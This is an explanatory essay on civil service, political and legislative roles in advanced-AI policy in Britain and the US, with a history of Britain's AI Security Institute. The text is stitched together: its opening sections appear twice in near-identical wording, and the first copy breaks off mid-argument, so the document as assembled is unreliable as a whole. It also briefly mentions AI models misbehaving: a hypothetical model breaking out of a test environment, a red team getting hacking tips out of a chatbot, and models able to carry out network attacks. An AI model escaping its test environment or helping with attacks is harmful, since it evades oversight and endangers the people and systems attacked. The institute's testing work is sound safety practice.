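# Civil service and political jobs in policy on advanced AI

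## Who does what in government when a policy on AI is made

People in civil service and political jobs in AI policy decide, draft, negotiate and enforce what a government does about advanced AI (or frontier AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and their expected successors. Their work includes writing laws on how companies test their models, licensing the export of AI chips, running government testing centres and briefing ministers who have many other subjects to deal with. Most do no technical research. The jobs fall into five kinds, which differ in who appoints people, who can dismiss them and which decisions the law leaves to them. A lot of what someone can achieve depends on these differences.

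### The five kinds of role

| Role | Who chooses them | Whom they answer to | How long they stay | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant | A department or agency, normally after open competition | Ministers in Britain; the head of the agency and ultimately the President in the US | Through changes of government | Whatever the law or a minister leaves to them, often guidance and individual cases |
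| Political appointee | The President and the White House personnel office; the Senate must also approve the most senior | The President | Usually no longer than the President who chose them | The direction of an office, plus any power the law attaches to the post |
| Special adviser (Britain) | A minister, with the Prime Minister's written approval | That minister and the Prime Minister | Until the minister moves or leaves, or the government ends | Nothing in law |
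| Legislative staff | A legislator or the leaders of a committee | The same people | As long as their employer keeps the seat or the chair, and wants them | Nothing in law; they prepare what legislators vote on |
| Elected politician | Voters | Voters and, in practice, their party | Until they lose or stand down | Laws and budgets; presidents and ministers also set policy |

In Britain, *The Civil Service code* (UK Government, 2015) requires officials to serve any government equally well, whatever they think of it in private. They must give ministers the evidence, including inconvenient facts. Once a minister has decided, they may not frustrate the decision by failing to act on it. An official who believes an instruction breaches the code can complain, ultimately to an independent commission, but must resign if they still cannot carry it out. So an official who thinks the government is underrating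 some risk from AI can argue the case privately before the minister decides, but must then help carry out whatever the minister chooses.

Career civil servants in the United States have less job security than they did. An agency must give most career employees notice before removing them, and they can appeal to an independent board. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains how a rule of February 2026 takes those rights away from career posts that influence policy. In June President Trump moved about 8,000 posts into the new category, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Nearly all are in the top career grades below the senior executives, and some involve drafting regulations and guidance. The White House says that hiring will stay non-partisan and that agencies will not consider political affiliation when removing people. Unions have challenged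 the policy in court. Wagner's *Judge* (2026) reported in October that the federal judge Jesse Furman had rejected the administration's argument that civil service law usurps presidential power. That ruling concerned dismissals that the administration had justified by the Constitution itself, so it probably does not settle what happens to the 8,000 posts. For now, a career employee drafting an AI rule in a US agency may have little more job security than a political appointee.

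The US government has far more political appointees than any comparable government. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) puts their number at about 3,700. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership* reports that most advanced democracies have between a few dozen and a few hundred. Many US appointees do not need Senate confirmation, including those in Schedule C, a class that covers policy advisers, chiefs of staff and other confidential posts. Schedule C had 1,835 members at the end of January 2026, the most in at least 40 years.

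Britain's nearest equivalent is the special adviser, a temporary civil servant who gives a minister political advice. The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2024) allows these advisers to comment on the advice that officials are preparing, but not to suppress or replace it. They may not authorise spending, use any legal power, or manage civil servants other than fellow special advisers. Ministers who want expertise more than political advice can bring in an expert adviser instead. The Institute for Government's *Special adviser appointments and the constitution* explains that departments can hire someone for up to two years without a full competition if the need is urgent or the skills are rare. Expert advisers hired this way are civil servants under the ordinary code, but governments have sometimes used the route for people who might otherwise have become special advisers,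 as Labour did in summer 2024.

Who does what depends on the constitution. American voters elect the President and Congress separately, so the two can block each other, while British ministers sit in Parliament and normally command a majority there. In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and the elected European Parliament and the ministers of the member states amend and pass them. The Commission consists of permanent officials working under commissioners whom national governments nominate.

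### One rule from idea to enforcement

Suppose a British government is considering a rule that would require any company that develops advanced AI to notify the government within three days when one of its models causes, or nearly causes, serious harm.

A rule requiring companies to report serious AI accidents probably begins as a paragraph that an official or special adviser writes in a note to a minister after reading about an accident. The special adviser can attach a warning that the rule will annoy companies the government is courting. The minister can end the matter by saying no or by never replying. If the minister is interested, officials have to turn the paragraph into a policy. They need to work out what counts as serious, whether a near miss counts if nobody outside the company noticed, whether reports go to a regulator or a department, and what the penalty is for failing to report.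 The government may publish its proposals and consult on them, and companies will press for narrow answers to these questions. The officials who write up the options have considerable influence over which answers the minister sees.

Then other departments have to agree. The minister usually seeks their agreement through a write-round, a letter asking every member of the relevant Cabinet committee to approve the proposal. A minister who objects writes to the committee's chair, and the Cabinet's own officials try to broker a deal or call a meeting. The committee's decision binds every minister, according to the Institute for Government. For the incident rule, the Treasury might object to the cost of a new inspectorate, or the Ministry of Defence might want an exemption for secret work.

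How much the write-round itself decides is open to dispute. PoliticsHome's *Whitehall Decision-Making Procedure Could Be Overhauled To Stop Delays* reports officials' complaints that departments have often settled their differences before the letters go out, and that the procedure can then add several weeks for nothing. Steve Baker, a former Conservative minister, called it the "bane of every minister's life", but thought that without it colleagues' decisions would take ministers by surprise. If the officials are right, the objection that guts the incident rule would come earlier and at a lower level, in a meeting between officials from two departments. The procedure may change. In June 2026 the Cabinet Office minister told Parliament that work on options for reform was still under way (Thomas-Symonds, 2026, *Collective Responsibility*).

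Once a policy is agreed, its bill still needs time in Parliament. Departments bid for places in the legislative programme, and the committee that manages it usually gets about twice as many bids as it has slots, according to the UK Government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025). The committee judges bids on priority and readiness and advises the Cabinet. Until it has agreed to include the bill, the minister should promise only to legislate "when parliamentary time allows". A bill on AI can fail at this stage even if nobody opposes it, because another bill, such as one on housing, is closer to ready.

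Once a bill has a slot in the legislative programme and the policy is agreed, a bill team in the department sends instructions to Parliamentary Counsel, the specialist lawyers who write government bills. Counsel send back draft clauses, the department comments, and the two sides redraft until they have a final text, which the programme committee must clear. Counsel can't veto the policy, but they can force a decision on something everyone has left vague, such as the meaning of "nearly causes".

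Members of both Houses can then amend the bill or vote it down, though a government with a solid majority will rarely lose an entire bill in the Commons. A similar bill would be harder to pass in the United States. Bills seldom pass Congress on their own, so supporters would try to add the rule to one that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Staff of the relevant committees would do much of the bargaining over the text.

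After that the matter returns to unelected officials. Ministers sign secondary legislation that fills in the details of the Act, and officials at the regulator write guidance with worked examples. Suppose a model breaks out of a test environment and harms nobody. Companies will report this if the guidance lists it as an incident, but many won't if the guidance leaves it out, and no legislator will have voted on the point. Inspectors then choose which reports to follow up and decide when a company's failure to report looks suspicious. A court can overturn their penalties, and a minister who dislikes the regime can let the inspectorate's budget shrink without changing the law.

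### Formal and informal power

The people who make AI policy in government hold two kinds of power, formal and informal. *The US AI policy landscape*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, uses "formal" only for legal authority to spend money, make rules, or grant and refuse licences, such as the US Commerce Department's control over exports of advanced chips. Informal power covers coordination, argument and agenda-setting. Nobody has to obey it, but it can influence officials who hold formal power, which is how small White House offices steer much larger agencies.

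In the case of the incident rule, the minister, the Cabinet committees, Parliament and the inspectors all have formal power. The official who wrote the first definition of "serious" had hardly any, but everyone who came later was editing that official's text. Special advisers are an even clearer case of influence without formal power. They control no budget and can sign nothing, but if the minister agrees, they may read almost every paper that goes to the minister and meet the people writing the advice while it is still in draft. Much of this influence depends on trust. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* points out that politicians have no time to become expert in every subject they handle, so they rely on people they trust to help them form a view.

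Informal power is also easier to lose than formal power. A special adviser loses access when the minister changes jobs, whereas an inspector keeps the right to demand documents until the law changes.

### Policy windows

Policymaking is less steady than a step-by-step account suggests, because most proposals sit idle most of the time. The standard explanation of why some suddenly advance comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem that government should address. In the second, specialists develop and debate proposals, often for years. The third is politics, including elections, changes of administration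 and the national mood. A policy window opens when something changes in the first or third stream, such as a disaster or a new president, and someone manages to connect an existing proposal to the problem now getting attention. Kingdon called the people who make this connection policy entrepreneurs. They need time, persistence and some standing that makes others listen, and they must act quickly because attention moves on.

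The American food laws of 1906 fit the account well. Congress passed new rules on meat safety four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel set in the Chicago meatpacking plants. President Theodore Roosevelt signed them on the same day as a wider law on food and drugs. Harvey Wiley, a civil servant who was chief chemist of the Agriculture Department, had campaigned for the wider law for years. The novel caused more public disgust than any official could have, and that disgust helped to pass the bill Wiley and his allies already had.

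Stories like this deserve a little caution, because people collect them after the fact and nobody keeps a list of the scandals that led to nothing. A policy window also helps whichever proposal is ready, good or bad. Still, 80,000 Hours seems right to conclude that people need expertise and contacts before a crisis, because there is no time to acquire them during it. For the incident rule, this means having a worked-out definition, a cost estimate and a few friendly officials in other departments before a serious accident makes the news.

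### Why researchers are not enough

Political scientists use the term state capacity for a government's ability to understand a problem and carry out its decisions. Technical researchers supply much of the understanding. For example, a government laboratory might find that a new model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack. Lawyers, negotiators and administrators then have to work out which existing law, if any, allows the government to act. They also have to write an order that will survive in court, find the money and persuade departments that would rather wait. To do this, they need to know enough about AI to understand the laboratory's findings and question them.

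80,000 Hours goes further and argues that this kind of work is often a tighter bottleneck than good ideas. The charity encourages people to take these jobs, so it has some stake in the claim. It offers a useful example, though I don't think the example shows quite what the charity wants it to. Congress passed major laws on opioids in 2016 and 2018, aimed mainly at prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because of illegally made fentanyl.

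## Who does what in government when a policy on AI is made

People in civil service and political jobs in AI policy decide, draft, negotiate and enforce government policy on advanced AI (also called frontier AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and their expected successors. Their work includes writing laws on how companies test their models, licensing the export of AI chips, running government testing centres and briefing ministers. Most of them do no technical research. Their jobs fall into five kinds, which differ in who appoints the holder, who can dismiss them and which decisions the law leaves to them. Much of what a person can achieve in one of these jobs depends on those differences.

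### The five kinds of role

| Role | Who chooses them | Whom they answer to | How long they stay | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant | A department or agency, normally after open competition | Ministers in Britain; the head of the agency and ultimately the President in the US | Through changes of government | Whatever the law or a minister leaves to them, often guidance and individual cases |
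| Political appointee | The President and the White House personnel office; the Senate must also approve the most senior | The President | Usually no longer than the President who chose them | The direction of an office, plus any power the law attaches to the post |
| Special adviser (Britain) | A minister, with the Prime Minister's written approval | That minister and the Prime Minister | Until the minister moves or leaves, or the government ends | Nothing in law |
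| Legislative staff | A legislator or the leaders of a committee | The same people | As long as their employer keeps the seat or the chair, and wants them | Nothing in law; they prepare what legislators vote on |
| Elected politician | Voters | Voters and, in practice, their party | Until they lose or stand down | Laws and budgets; presidents and ministers also set policy |

In Britain, *The Civil Service code* (UK Government, 2015) requires officials to serve any government equally well, whatever they think of it in private. They must give ministers the evidence, including inconvenient facts. Once a minister has decided, they may not frustrate the decision by failing to act on it. An official who believes an instruction breaches the code can take a complaint as far as the Civil Service Commission, but must resign if they still cannot carry out the instruction. So an official who thinks the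 government is underrating some risk from AI can argue the case privately before the decision, but must then help carry out whatever the minister chose.

Career civil servants in the United States have less job security than they did. An agency must give most career employees notice before removing them, and they can appeal to an independent board. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains how a February 2026 rule takes those rights away from career posts that influence policy. In June President Trump moved about 8,000 posts into the new category, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Nearly all are at the top career grades below the senior executives, and some involve drafting regulations and guidance. The White House says that hiring will stay non-partisan and that agencies will not consider political affiliation when they remove people.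 Unions have challenged the policy in court. In October, Wagner's *Judge* (2026) reported that the federal judge Jesse Furman had rejected the administration's argument that civil service law usurps presidential power. That ruling concerned dismissals that the administration had justified by the Constitution itself, so it probably does not settle what happens to the 8,000 posts. For now, a career employee drafting an AI rule in a US agency may have little more job security than a political appointee.

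The United States has far more political appointees than any comparable country. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) puts the number at about 3,700, whereas most other countries have between a few dozen and a few hundred, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*. Many US appointees do not need Senate confirmation. These include Schedule C appointees, who work as policy advisers, chiefs of staff and in other confidential posts. There were 1,835 of them at the end of January 2026, the most in at least 40 years.

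Britain's nearest equivalent is the special adviser, a temporary civil servant who gives a minister political advice. The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2024) lets these advisers comment on the advice that officials are preparing, but not suppress or replace it. They may not authorise spending, use any legal power or manage civil servants other than fellow special advisers. For ministers who want expertise more than politics, the Institute for Government's *Special adviser appointments and the constitution* explains that departments can hire someone for up to two years without a full competition if the need is urgent or the skills are rare. Experts hired this way are civil servants under the ordinary code, although governments have sometimes used the route for people who might otherwise have become special advisers, as Labour did in summer 2024.

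How these people share power depends on the constitution. American voters elect the President and Congress separately, so the two can block each other. British ministers sit in Parliament and normally command a majority there. In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and the elected European Parliament and the ministers of the member states amend and pass them. The Commission consists of permanent officials working under commissioners whom national governments nominate.

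### One rule from idea to enforcement

In a hypothetical example, a British government is considering a rule that would require any company developing advanced AI to tell the government within three days if one of its models causes, or nearly causes, serious harm.

A rule requiring AI companies to report serious accidents probably begins when an official or a special adviser reads about an accident and suggests the rule in a note to a minister. The special adviser can attach a warning that it will annoy companies the government is trying to win over. The minister can end the matter by saying no or by never replying. If the minister is interested, officials have to turn the suggestion into a policy. They work out what counts as serious, whether a near miss counts if nobody outside the company noticed, whether reports go to a regulator or a department, and what the penalty is for failing to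 report. The government may publish its proposals and consult on them, and companies will press for narrow requirements. The officials who write up the options have a good deal of say over which ones the minister sees.

Other departments then have to agree, usually through a write-round, in which the minister writes to every member of the relevant Cabinet committee for approval. A minister who objects writes to the committee's chair, and the Cabinet's own officials try to broker a deal or call a meeting. The Institute for Government notes that the committee's decision binds every minister. For the incident rule, the Treasury might object to the cost of a new inspectorate, or the Ministry of Defence might want an exemption for secret work.

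How much the write-round decides is open to dispute. In PoliticsHome's *Whitehall Decision-Making Procedure Could Be Overhauled To Stop Delays*, officials complain that departments have often settled their differences before the letters go out, and that the procedure can then needlessly add several weeks. Steve Baker, a former Conservative minister, called it the "bane of every minister's life", but also thought that without it colleagues' decisions would take ministers by surprise. If the officials are right, the objection that removes most of the incident rule's substance would come earlier, in a meeting between officials of two departments. The procedure may change. In *Collective Responsibility*, Thomas-Symonds (2026), the Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in June 2026 that work on options for reform was continuing.

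Once a policy is agreed, any bill it needs must still get time in Parliament. Government bills get at most about a third of the time in the Commons chamber. Departments bid for places in the legislative programme, and the committee that manages it usually receives about twice as many bids as it has slots, according to the UK Government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025). The committee judges bids on priority and readiness and advises the Cabinet. Until the committee has agreed to include the bill, the minister should promise only to legislate "when parliamentary time allows". An AI bill can therefore miss out even if nobody opposes it, because a bill on another subject, such as housing, is closer to ready.

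Once a bill has a slot in the legislative programme and an agreed policy, a bill team in the department sends instructions to Parliamentary Counsel, the specialist lawyers who write government bills. Counsel send back draft clauses, the department comments, and they redraft until they have a final text, which the programme committee must clear. Counsel cannot veto the policy, but they can force a decision on wording everyone has left vague, such as the meaning of "nearly causes".

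Members of both Houses can then amend the bill or vote it down, though a government with a solid majority will rarely lose the whole bill in the Commons. An American version would be harder to pass. The careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in *The US AI policy landscape* that bills rarely pass Congress on their own. Supporters of the rule would try to add it to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, and staff on the relevant committees would do much of the bargaining over the text.

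After that, the matter returns to unelected officials. Ministers sign secondary legislation that fills in the details of the Act, and officials at the regulator write guidance with worked examples. For example, a model might break out of a test environment and harm nobody. Companies will report this if the guidance lists it as an incident, but many won't if the guidance leaves it out, and no legislator will have voted on the point. Finally, inspectors choose which reports to follow up and which companies seem suspiciously silent. A court can overturn their penalties, and a minister who dislikes the regime can weaken it without changing the law by letting the inspectorate's budget shrink.

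### Formal and informal power

The people involved in making policy hold two sorts of power. Formal power, as 80,000 Hours uses the term, is the legal authority to spend money, make rules, or grant and refuse licences. For example, the US Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips. Informal power covers coordination, argument and agenda-setting. Nobody has to obey it, but it can influence the officials who hold formal power, which is how small White House offices steer much larger agencies.

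The minister, the Cabinet committees, Parliament and the inspectors all have formal power over the incident rule. The official who wrote the first definition of "serious" had hardly any, but everyone who came later was editing that official's text. Special advisers are an even clearer example of influence without formal power. They control no budget and can sign nothing, but they may read almost every paper sent to the minister if the minister agrees, and they can meet the people writing the advice while it is still in draft. Much of this influence depends on trust. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, politicians have no time to become expert in every subject they handle, so they rely on people they trust to help them form a view.

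Informal power is easier to lose than formal power. A special adviser loses access when their minister changes jobs, whereas an inspector keeps the right to demand documents until the law changes.

### Policy windows

Most policy proposals spend most of their time waiting, but some suddenly move. The standard account of why comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem that government should deal with. In the second, specialists develop proposals and argue over them, often for years. The third is politics, including elections, changes of administration and the national mood. A policy window opens when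 something changes in the first or third stream, such as a disaster or a new president, and people can then attach an existing proposal to the problem that is getting attention. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They need persistence and some claim to a hearing, and they have to act quickly, before attention moves on.

The American food laws of 1906 fit the account well. Congress passed new rules on meat safety four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the Chicago meatpacking plants. President Theodore Roosevelt signed them on the same day as a wider law on food and drugs, for which Harvey Wiley, a civil servant and the Agriculture Department's chief chemist, had campaigned for years. Sinclair stirred up more public disgust than any official could have, and by then Wiley and his allies had a bill ready.

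Stories like this call for a little caution, because people collect them after the fact and nobody keeps a list of the scandals that led to nothing. A window also helps whatever proposal is ready, good or bad. Still, 80,000 Hours seems right to conclude from the idea that people should build expertise and contacts before a crisis, because there is no time to do so during one. For the incident rule, this means having a worked-out definition, a cost estimate and a few friendly officials in other departments before a serious accident makes the news.

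### Why researchers are not enough

State capacity is a government's ability to understand a problem and carry out what it decides. Technical researchers supply a large part of the understanding. A government laboratory might establish, for example, that a new model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack. Lawyers, negotiators and administrators then have to work out which existing law, if any, allows the government to act, write an order that will survive in court, find the money and persuade the departments that would rather wait. To do this, they need to know enough about AI to understand the laboratory's findings and question them.

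80,000 Hours argues that carrying out policy is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with good ideas. The charity encourages people to take government jobs, so it has some stake in the claim, but it gives a useful example. Congress passed major laws on opioids in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions. Deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. That looks at least as much like a failure to understand the problem as a failure to carry out a decision. The two may be hard to separate when the problem keeps changing, as AI does every few months, and a government needs people who will notice when last year's definition of an incident no longer covers the incidents that are happening.

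A government can also lose capacity it already has. In the United States, the number of career senior executives, who manage the workforce under political appointees, fell by nearly three in ten, from 8,127 at the end of the Biden administration to 5,837 in January 2026. The Partnership for Public Service, which wants Congress to cap political appointments, argues that agencies are losing institutional memory and technical ability as these executives leave. The White House replies that the government still performs its core functions, and that the old protections let officials obstruct policies that voters had chosen. The headcount can't settle that dispute, but it does mean there are fewer career executives to turn a new reporting duty into forms, deadlines and a team of inspectors.

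## Outsiders who built Britain's AI testing institute, 2023 to mid-2026

At the start of 2023, the British government had almost no technical capacity in advanced AI. The technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived that June to chair a new taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then employed about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023). Three years later, the taskforce had become the AI Security Institute (AISI), with more than 100 technical staff and access to models that American companies had not yet released. Researchers ran its tests, but they depended on colleagues who found the money, got exceptions to the hiring rules and persuaded the companies to cooperate.

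### From one researcher to a taskforce

The lone researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, whom the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had recruited as an adviser. Rajkumar paused a PhD to start in April 2023. That month, Donelan and the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Its remit covered safety, uses of AI in public services, and Britain's own AI capabilities.

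In May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He later recalled them saying that the pace of progress had surprised even them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile from May 2026, traces the institute's origin to that meeting. The meeting can't fully explain the origin, because ministers had announced the taskforce a month earlier, but it probably helped to change the taskforce's purpose. By September the taskforce's stated mission was to evaluate risks from the most advanced models, and in November DSIT's policy teams took over the rest of its remit. Kingdon's idea of a policy window fits this fairly well, because a funded body already existed when the Prime Minister turned his attention to risk.

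Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, which is unusual access for someone new to government, but his formal power was much more limited. Although he called the taskforce a start-up inside government, DSIT's most senior official remained responsible for its spending, the Treasury applied its normal controls, and ministers answered to Parliament.

Within 11 weeks he had hired researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profits. He estimated that together they had over 50 years of frontier experience, compared with Rajkumar's three. Years of experience are an odd measure of state capacity, but the comparison shows how little there had been. Some recruits did not have to leave their old jobs. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining a professor at Oxford, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined temporarily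 on secondment.

The outsiders also needed people who knew how to get things done in Whitehall. Hogarth brought in Ollie Ilott, a civil servant who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, as the taskforce's director. Ilott had earlier led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team and worked on Brexit legislation. Another official, Nate Burnikell, was head of safety. According to the government biography *Nate Burnikell*, he had worked on Covid and on the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees, and he later led AISI's technical research teams. Hogarth's advisory board included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Having the two security officials on the board probably made it easier for the security agencies to trust a group of newcomers.

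### The summit and the terms of the new institute

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The summit gave the taskforce a deadline, which Hogarth used in appeals for recruits. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety, and 11 countries agreed with the leading companies to work together on testing. Sunak also announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the government's work on both the summit and the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's staff biography, *Henry de Zoete*.

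In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers stated that the institute was not a regulator and would not decide what regulation the government adopted. They also said it would not declare any model safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. These modest terms probably made the institute much easier to set up. It needed no Act of Parliament, so it did not have to compete for a place in the legislative programme, and the companies had little reason to oppose it.

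### Keeping the money through a change of government

The Conservative government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Labour won the election of July 2024, and de Zoete left his post that month. The new government kept the institute but changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, which suggested a narrower focus on criminals and hostile states. However, in a letter to Parliament that month, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, repeated a warning that risks might also come from the models themselves.

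Labour's Spending Review of June 2025 gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The Star reported that the government's total backing had reached £360 million by May 2026. That figure must cover several years, because AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. Its American counterpart received far less, about $10 million for the year. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

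AISI's funding survived a change of party, perhaps partly because permanent officials such as Ilott and Burnikell stayed and could explain its work to new ministers. Ministers could also see results by then. The institute had evaluated 16 models in its first year, and other countries were setting up institutes of their own.

### Exceptions to the hiring rules

The civil service usually fills jobs by open competition, to stop ministers from giving them to their friends. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, has the legal power to allow exceptions, as its head reminded departments in a letter (Stuart, 2024). The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field in which the civil service struggles to recruit.

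In 2024, AISI approached the Civil Service Commission, the recruitment regulator, about its difficulty hiring. It wanted some of the most sought-after specialists in the world, and they had firm expectations about how an employer should recruit them, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Civil service recruiters often hide candidates' names to prevent bias, and interview panels use standard questions and scores. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that both practices could make it harder to spot unusual technical talent. A researcher's reputation may rest on a few papers that a general panel has never heard of.

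AISI therefore piloted "Class Approvals", which let it hire faster while keeping interviews and outside oversight. Judging by the name, the regulator approves a type of post in advance, so AISI does not have to argue for each person. Getting this agreed took administrative work that few researchers would have known how to do, and the whole technical programme depended on it. Some obstacles remained. Security vetting is slow and can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions. Wallich also complained of rigid promotion rules.

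The AI Security Institute had just over 30 technical researchers by May 2024, when Hogarth wrote its *Fourth progress report*, and more than 100 by mid-2026. The Star gives "roughly 100 employees", but the institute's own figure excludes its policy, operations and strategy teams, so the total must be higher.

### What the jobs cost the people who took them

AISI staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service. AISI's June 2026 advertisement for a new director, *Director AISI*, gave a salary range of £100,000 to £162,500, so a senior researcher could earn more than a director at the bottom of that range. The pay is still low for the AI industry, where several of the staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Some described their time at AISI as a tour of duty, meaning a fixed period in government by someone whose career is elsewhere.

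Non-technical staff earn much less than researchers. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a strategy lead at £54,415. The job required a deep understanding of how Whitehall works, and experience in a minister's private office was an advantage. People with that background probably did not turn down millions to join the institute, but the researchers depend on their work.

Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models his staff would test, and he sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and its value was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. New share issues would have diluted an early investor's holding, but he almost certainly gave up a great deal of money. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told the New York Times. He probably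 could not have kept the shares, because the argument for the taskforce was that companies should not judge their own models, and a chair who profited whenever Anthropic did well would have undermined it.

Jade Leung came from the policy side of the industry. She co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and ran its research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020, according to BusinessCloud. She then led OpenAI's governance team. She joined the British government in October 2023, became AISI's chief technology officer in spring 2024, and from August 2025 was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Holding both jobs let her report test results to the Prime Minister unusually directly, but it also made AISI rely heavily on one person who now had to divide her time. She gave up both full-time roles in September 2026 because of personal circumstances and became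 AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Adam Beaumont took much less of a risk. Though an outsider to the institute, he had worked in government since 2007, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, and had a government career to go back to. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that he became AISI's interim director in autumn 2025, when Ilott was promoted within DSIT. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026. De Zoete, who had come back to government that spring, succeeded him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) and Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). De Zoete had previously been a Conservative adviser, and now led the institute as a civil servant under a Labour government.

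### Negotiating access to unreleased models

AISI wants to test models before their release, while companies can still fix what the testers find, but it has no legal right to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind promised the taskforce deep access in 2023, and the Bletchley agreement brought in more companies. But in 2024 a committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and asked the next government to name any company that had refused, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*.

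Access had improved by November 2024, when the AI Safety Institute (AISI) listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies working with it. Its count of 16 evaluations may include models that were already public, so it does not show how often AISI tested models before release. The best evidence of its standing came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement.

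Companies agree to this partly because AISI provides a useful service. Its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI reports such problems to the company, which tries to fix them and reports back. Testers also need secret knowledge about weapons to judge how dangerous a model's answers are. The government has that knowledge, and companies can't easily get it elsewhere.

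AISI's negotiators also worked with other governments. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed that their institutes would work together on testing, and the institutes later ran several joint exercises. A partnership with Canada followed in May and allowed secondments between the two countries' institutes. AISI also announced an office in San Francisco, where it hoped to recruit people who did not want to move to London.

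How much the companies share is less clear. AISI says it has privileged access to their development methods, but The Star reports that AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained. Both may be partly right, since the arrangement is voluntary and companies can choose to disclose some things and hold back others.

### From test results to advice

In spring 2026 AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours. AISI's policy staff, some of whom had worked in Downing Street or the security agencies, connected the researchers with the officials who had to decide how to respond.

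Much of this advice is private. AISI works directly with the national security agencies, and Wallich and a colleague developed training on advanced AI that reached more than 400 civil servants. AISI also publishes some of its findings. In December 2025 it released its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of tests, which the government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute also funds other people's research, through a grants team that turns research priorities into funding schemes and has more than £15 million to give out.

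The public cannot easily tell how often the advice changes a decision, because AISI shares a lot of its research only with government and the companies. It does this partly for the good reason that a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous.

AISI's most open advice is an international report on the science of AI safety, which it organises but does not write. The governments at Bletchley agreed to commission the report, with Bengio as chair and AISI as the secretariat, a job that involves as much diplomacy as science. An interim version came out in May 2024, with representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations. A full report followed in 2025 and a second in February 2026. According to Westminster Brief, 100 experts guided the second. The reports summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. This presumably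 helped to keep so many governments involved, since they could accept an account of the evidence without agreeing on what to do about it.

### No legal powers

AISI reported in November 2024 that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, so that an Act of Parliament would establish it and define its role. AISI considered this critical to its power and independence. The plan then stalled. When the minister Feryal Clark was asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, she answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Parallel Parliament also recorded another minister giving much the same answer in October. In November 2026 MPs still listed the lack of any legal power of access as one of the gaps in British law, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's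 *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

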